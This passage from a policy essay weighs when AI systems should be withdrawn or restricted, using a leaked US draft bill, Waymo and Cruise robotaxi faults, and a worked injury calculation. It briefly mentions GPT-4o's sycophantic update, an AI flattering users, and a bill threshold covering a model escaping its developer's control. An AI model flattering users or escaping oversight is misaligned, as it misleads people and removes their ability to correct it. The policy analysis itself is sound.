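Withdrawing a model would also affect far more people than withdrawing one product. If the Commission had forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4o to stop one talking bear, every European business that had built on the model would have lost it. A national authority can instead use consumer law against the maker of a single bad toy. The Commission could order a provider to stop distributing a model with published weights, but a recall would have no practical effect.

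### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

The United States has no law like Article 93, and in 2026 Anthropic tried to shape one. In June, it called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for governments to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". It then circulated a draft bill to members of Congress, and Politico published the draft on October 16.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model. The department would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent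 evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours, but the companies could pay the evaluators.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that officials could abuse the substantial power to stop a model, so a court should apply a meaningful standard. He added that the court could still act quickly in an emergency and that the thresholds came from existing California law. The June order gives his argument some support, because the government shut down two models without explaining its concern in any detail.

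Critics objected most to how hard it would be to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim preferred the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI criticized the lack of licensing for evaluators, who might compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Lax checks would also weaken the court procedure, since the government would rely on those evaluators for much of its evidence.

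Mowshowitz argued that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. But he called the June order ad hoc and damaging to relations with US allies, and wanted a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court. Despite the angry reaction, both sides accept that the government needs some power to stop a model and that a court should check it. They disagree mostly about whether the model should stay available while the court decides.

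One possible compromise comes from US workplace safety law, which lets the government ask a judge for a temporary order against an imminent danger without first notifying the employer. A similar rule for AI, combined with a prompt hearing like the one the FDA gives device makers, could let the government stop a hosted model the same day and still limit the harm from a mistaken order.

The draft's effect on existing powers is also unclear. Cimino said it would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, but that is hard to reconcile with a ban on any other agency suspending a model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. It also said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds, but it offered only further discussion of the standard for blocking a model.

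Neither the bear nor the chatbots would meet the draft's standard. A chatbot that drove hundreds of vulnerable people to harm themselves wouldn't qualify, because the harm wouldn't come from a weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. Under the draft, states could still protect children and courts could still award damages. But lawsuits usually come after an injury, and adults would have less protection than children.

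The word "imminent" causes the most trouble for downloadable models. A court can still stop a hosted model when an attack is days away, but if the developer published the weights months earlier, the attacker already has a copy and a court order against the developer would not stop the attack. The law would have to let a court consider, before release, what people could later do with the weights, even if nobody is yet planning an attack.

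## When should a system be withdrawn rather than repaired?

A developer should withdraw a dangerous system if nobody can repair it quickly or keep it away from the situations where it hurts people. The decision is harder when a system has a serious fault but is still safer, on average, than what it replaced. Some researchers and companies argue that such a system should stay in use while engineers fix it, because more people would die without it. Others, including the self-driving safety researcher Koopman, argue that a good average doesn't excuse a specific danger the developer could have avoided.

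Waymo's freeway ban raised this question. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports both the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes and California's finding that the company's cars were an "imminent hazard". Both claims can be true, because the crash figures don't cover freeways.

### The case for keeping a safer system in use

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes research by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who compared introducing self-driving cars when they are merely better than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Introducing them earlier could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The research was about when to first release the cars, but the reasoning also applies to withdrawing them, because most passengers who lose a safer car will go back to one with a human driver.

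Waymo says at least 841 people avoided injuries over its first 270 million driverless miles. It seems to count one person per crash, since its figures suggest it avoided the same number of injury crashes. These people matter as much as those the cars injure, but nobody can identify them, so nobody speaks for them when a regulator considers a ban. The surgeon Jonathan Slotkin, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, sees a "public health imperative" to expand the use of such cars. John Stossel's *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (Reason, 2026) puts it more bluntly in its title.

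This argument depends on the average staying good. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes past miles a weaker guide to future performance. A single event can also cause a whole fleet to fail at once. During power outages in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) had already listed a large power outage among the events that could cause many crashes together and upset forecasts that assume independent failures.

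Comparing a car with the average can also credit the wrong feature. Suppose a carmaker adds automatic emergency braking and a self-driving feature to the same model. The braking might prevent more crashes than the self-driving feature causes, making the car safer than the average car, but it would be safer still with the self-driving feature switched off. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. For a feature that owners can switch off, the right baseline is the same car with the feature off.

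The argument's biggest weakness is that it usually compares keeping the whole system with removing all of it, when a developer can often remove the dangerous part and keep most of the benefit.

### The case against relying on the average

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, object first to shifting risk from one group to another. They quote Goodall's example of self-driving cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. The cars save 900 lives overall, but pedestrians bear a new risk for the benefit of the people inside. A European Commission ethics report from 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total risk falls.

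Taken literally, that recommendation would block a change that saved thousands of people if it made one small group slightly worse off. With enough categories, such as cyclists at dusk or workers on freeway ramps, some group will always look worse off, if only by chance. A more workable rule would allow small increases in a group's risk but not large ones, and would require the developer to remove any increase it could at reasonable cost.

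It is also unclear how far this objection applies to Waymo's freeway fault. Nobody has shown that its cars endanger road workers more than human drivers do, because nobody knows how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The better criticism is that Waymo could have avoided the danger by staying off freeways.

Carelessness is a separate objection to a system. A court judges a driver on what happened in a particular crash, and Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills someone, they would hold the manufacturer responsible even if its cars had halved road deaths.

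People who judge a system by its average safety record can reply that responsibility for harm doesn't require removal. A hospital can compensate the victim of a surgeon's mistake and stay open, and a robotaxi company could do the same. But unlike one driver's carelessness, a flaw in driving software affects every car that runs it and will recur until someone fixes it. This is a strong case for restricting the cars immediately, but not necessarily for taking them off every street.

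US vehicle law is closer to Koopman's position. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that NHTSA hasn't historically weighed a vehicle's overall record when deciding whether it has a defect. Tesla, for example, had to recall software that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Koopman and Widen think such software would still pose an unreasonable risk even if a study found that rolling stops prevented rear-end crashes. They propose treating safety as a set of limits that a system must meet, only one of which is a good overall record. They concede that some limits might reduce overall safety. A regulator that imposes such a limit should say how many extra injuries it expects.

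The public may demand more safety than either argument requires. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that people might tolerate self-driving cars four to five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's injury crash rate is five to six times lower than human drivers', so Waymo would meet only the lower standard. These figures help a company predict whether people will accept its cars, but they don't show which policy would injure fewer people.

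### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was traveling at 17 miles per hour when it braked and hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

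Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car braked hard and had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour when it hit the girl. In the company's computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same position hits her at about 14 miles per hour. Collision energy rises with the square of speed, so that impact would have had more than five times the energy. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction may have spared her a serious injury.

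Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replies that the model tests only how a driver reacts once the child is visible, not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and a child running out from between cars is not surprising at drop-off time. Koopman also told Axios for *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have faster reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

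Waymo's own figures suggest that a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour, a fall of 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is about 15.9. A car traveling at 15 miles per hour that braked equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of the point of impact. This is a rough calculation, and the girl might still have run into the stopped car. But it shows that Waymo's account of its car's reactions and Koopman's criticism of its speed can both be right.

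The car was below the 25-mile-per-hour speed limit when it hit her, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. That is possible, but a car leaving the slower zone at exactly 15 miles per hour could have reached 17 within a few yards without accelerating hard.

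NHTSA opened an investigation on January 28, covering an estimated 3,067 cars. Its main question, set out in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), is whether the car that struck the child exercised "appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency is also examining whether Waymo's cars keep to speed limits near schools and what this car did after the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, is investigating separately and had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary findings on March 3.

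Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. Claims Journal still mentioned both investigations on November 23, almost two months past NHTSA's eight-month target for a preliminary evaluation. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, called on Waymo to publish its video of the crash, which would let outsiders judge how chaotic the street looked beforehand.

A child suffered a minor injury when a Waymo robotaxi struck them outside an elementary school. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that, according to federal records, this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child. Even so, one minor injury is a poor reason to withdraw thousands of cars. Waymo could lower its cars' speed near schools at the start and end of the day without waiting for the investigations, and this would add only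 a minute or two to passengers' trips.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A robotaxi company provides one million trips a month, and 4% of them pass a school at drop-off or pick-up time. The system injures 50 people per million of these school trips and one person per million other trips. Human drivers, who would otherwise carry the passengers, injure four people per million trips of either kind.

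If the company changes nothing, it should expect this many injuries a month:

40,000 × 50/1,000,000 + 960,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2.00 + 0.96 = 2.96

If the operator withdraws the service, human drivers make all the trips and injure 4.00 people. If it bars its cars from schools at those times, human drivers take over only the 40,000 dangerous trips and injure 0.16 people, while the cars injure 0.96 on the other trips, for a total of 1.12. If the bar catches only half of the dangerous trips, the total is 2.04, because the cars injure 1.00 people on the dangerous trips they still make and 0.96 on the other trips, and human drivers injure 0.08 on the trips they take over.

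The last column of the table shows what happens if the system injures 100 people per million dangerous trips instead of 50.

| What the company does | Injuries a month, at 50 per million | Injuries a month, at 100 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 2.96 | 4.96 |
| Withdraws the service | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Bars all dangerous trips | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| Bars half of them | 2.04 | 3.04 |

At the lower rate, leaving the system in service unchanged results in about one fewer injury a month than withdrawing it, as people who judge a system by its average safety would expect. But trips past schools are 12.5 times as dangerous as they would be with human drivers, which is Koopman's objection. Barring the system from all trips past schools addresses both concerns, because it results in the fewest injuries and leaves nobody at greater risk than with human drivers.

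At the higher rate of 100 injuries per million dangerous trips, changing nothing is worse than withdrawal; the two are equal at 76. But even at the higher rate, a bar on dangerous trips has to stop only a quarter of them to match withdrawal. On expected injuries alone, a company should therefore withdraw the whole service only if it can barely restrict it. Koopman's complaint would still apply to a bar that stopped only half of the dangerous trips, since each one that got through would be 25 times as risky as a trip with a human driver.

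The company also wouldn't know which column it was in. At a true rate of 50, it would expect two injuries a month on the dangerous trips but see four or more in about one month in seven. At a rate of 100, it would expect four, so it couldn't decide whether to withdraw the system based on a single bad month. Barring the trips is the best choice at either rate, so the company can do that while it collects more data.

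### Can the developer contain the danger?

A restriction works only if the company can recognize the dangerous condition in time. Schools and freeways are on maps, and school hours are public, but the company can't look up flash floods or new arrangements of traffic cones the same way. A learned model is also worst at recognizing what was missing from its training data. Koopman and Widen give the example of software that might not recognize a construction worker dressed in yellow as a worker, or even as a person, if its training data included too few people in yellow.

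Barring Waymo's cars from freeways worked because it didn't rely on their doubtful ability to recognize construction zones. Koopman concludes from Waymo's trouble with floods, school buses and construction zones that temporary restrictions are hard to enforce. This is true of restrictions that depend on forecasts or the car's own judgment, but much less true of those that depend on location and time.

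A company should widen a restriction until it no longer depends on the part that failed. Sometimes the restriction then covers the entire driverless service, as it did for Cruise.

Not knowing a fault's cause is a weak reason to withdraw a system if the developer can still contain the fault. Waymo hadn't explained its flood fault when it filed the recall, but it knew that the danger was on flooded, higher-speed roads, and suspending service before heavy rain would have contained it. OpenAI didn't need a full explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy to restore the previous version. An unknown cause becomes a stronger reason to withdraw when the developer can't predict where the fault will appear next. The school bus violations came close to this, because the NTSB traced one of them to a remote assistant's mistake, which a software repair would not have prevented.

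A failed repair is stronger evidence for withdrawal, since it shows that the developer was wrong about both the fault and its own tests. Koopman asks what has changed to make anyone believe that Waymo's next quick fix will work, and regulators should ask the same of any company whose repair has failed. If the fault could kill someone, the company should also restrict the system more tightly than it did before the failed repair. Waymo did this in May, when it went from limiting freeway driving to stopping it completely. It did not tighten restrictions after its school bus repair failed, and kept driving during school hours.

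### What would people lose if the system went away?

Stopping a system requires less evidence when the potential harm is severe. Cruise estimated that the fault that led its car to drag a pedestrian could have caused a crash with a risk of serious injury as often as once every 10 million miles. Human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about two crashes over that distance that seriously injure or kill someone, so this fault alone could have caused about half as many serious crashes as human drivers have from all causes. Suspending the driverless cars until Cruise had repaired the fault would have been reasonable even if the company had concealed nothing.

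Some decisions are also irreversible. A robotaxi company can restart its service if a suspension turns out to be a mistake, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. The developer therefore has to apply the test for withdrawal before release.

The case for withdrawal is clearest when a better substitute is already available. Hospitals that kept Epic's original sepsis model after its more accurate replacement came out could retire it with some work, and their patients would probably lose nothing. Similarly, ChatGPT's users could go straight back to the earlier version of GPT-4o.

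The effect of suspending a robotaxi service depends on how its passengers would travel instead. Someone who would drive home tired is much less safe without the service, but someone who would take a train is somewhat safer, because public transport is far safer than human driving, as Koopman and Widen note. A company that assumes every passenger would travel by car will probably overestimate the harm of a suspension.

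If nobody has shown that a system helps, people may lose very little when it is withdrawn. A child who loses a talking bear has other toys, so even a small chance that the bear will explain how to light a match is enough reason to withdraw it. Where people have come to depend on a product, as with Character.AI, the company may need to phase it out, but their dependence isn't a reason to keep it on the market.

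### When the developer has hidden something

Concealment by a company affects every other judgment about its system, because regulators get most of their figures from companies. In the worked example, a company that reported 50 injuries per million dangerous trips when the true rate was 100 would persuade a regulator to allow a system that was worse than no system to keep running.

Cruise is the only company in the cases recorded here that admitted submitting a false report. Its repair was fairly simple, but the DMV had no good reason to accept Cruise's word that it worked. When a company has submitted a false report, a regulator should suspend the system until an outsider has checked the company's logs, even if the fault itself looks modest.

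Not every omission warrants suspending a system. OpenAI's first account of the sycophantic update left out the testers' doubts, but the company had already removed the update and disclosed the doubts within days. Koopman notes that Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones all came after prominent news stories, but concedes that this doesn't prove the stories caused them. Slow disclosure is a reason to require faster reports, and it becomes a reason for suspension if it keeps a regulator from learning about a danger while people are still exposed to it.

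### What should a return to service require?

A company that wants to return a withdrawn system to the market should have to show more than that the last fault is gone. The slides *Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025) argue that the car industry's usual standard, the absence of unreasonable risk, means only that a product isn't dangerous enough to recall. Koopman compares a product that only meets this standard to food that is merely non-toxic, which few people would want to eat.

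The company should first explain every known incident, including any that its proposed cause doesn't fit. It should then test the repaired system in the dangerous condition without putting anyone at risk. A robotaxi can drive past schools with a specialist ready to brake, and a hospital can run a sepsis model without showing nurses its alerts, then compare the alerts with what happened to the patients. Someone outside the company should check the results, with access to the raw logs if the company has hidden anything before.

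Injuries are too rare for a company to prove that a repair works by counting them alone. In the worked example, the company would want to show that its cars injure fewer than four people per million trips past schools, the human rate. By the rule of three, it would need 750,000 such trips without an injury, which would take almost 19 months at full service. It should therefore also count near misses, such as hard braking for a child. If near misses were 100 times as common as injuries, 7,500 trips without one would support the same conclusion. This holds only if the repair doesn't change the ratio of near misses to injuries, so the company would still have to watch for injuries afterwards.

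A withdrawn system should return gradually, with a written rule for stopping it again. For Waymo's freeway rides, the rule could be a halt after any entry into a closed lane. Monitoring also has to last. According to Sataua, Waymo began to bring back freeway rides in late July 2026, and the next entries it reported started on October 1, so the return would have looked successful for two months.

When regulators impose a restriction, they should publish what evidence they would need to lift it, so that it lasts no longer than necessary. This matters more when the restriction is broader. Suppose the repair in the worked example makes trips past schools as safe as all the others, so that a full service would injure one person a month. Waiting 19 months for proof would then lead to about two extra injuries if the cars were barred only from driving past schools, but about 57 if the whole service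 stayed shut.
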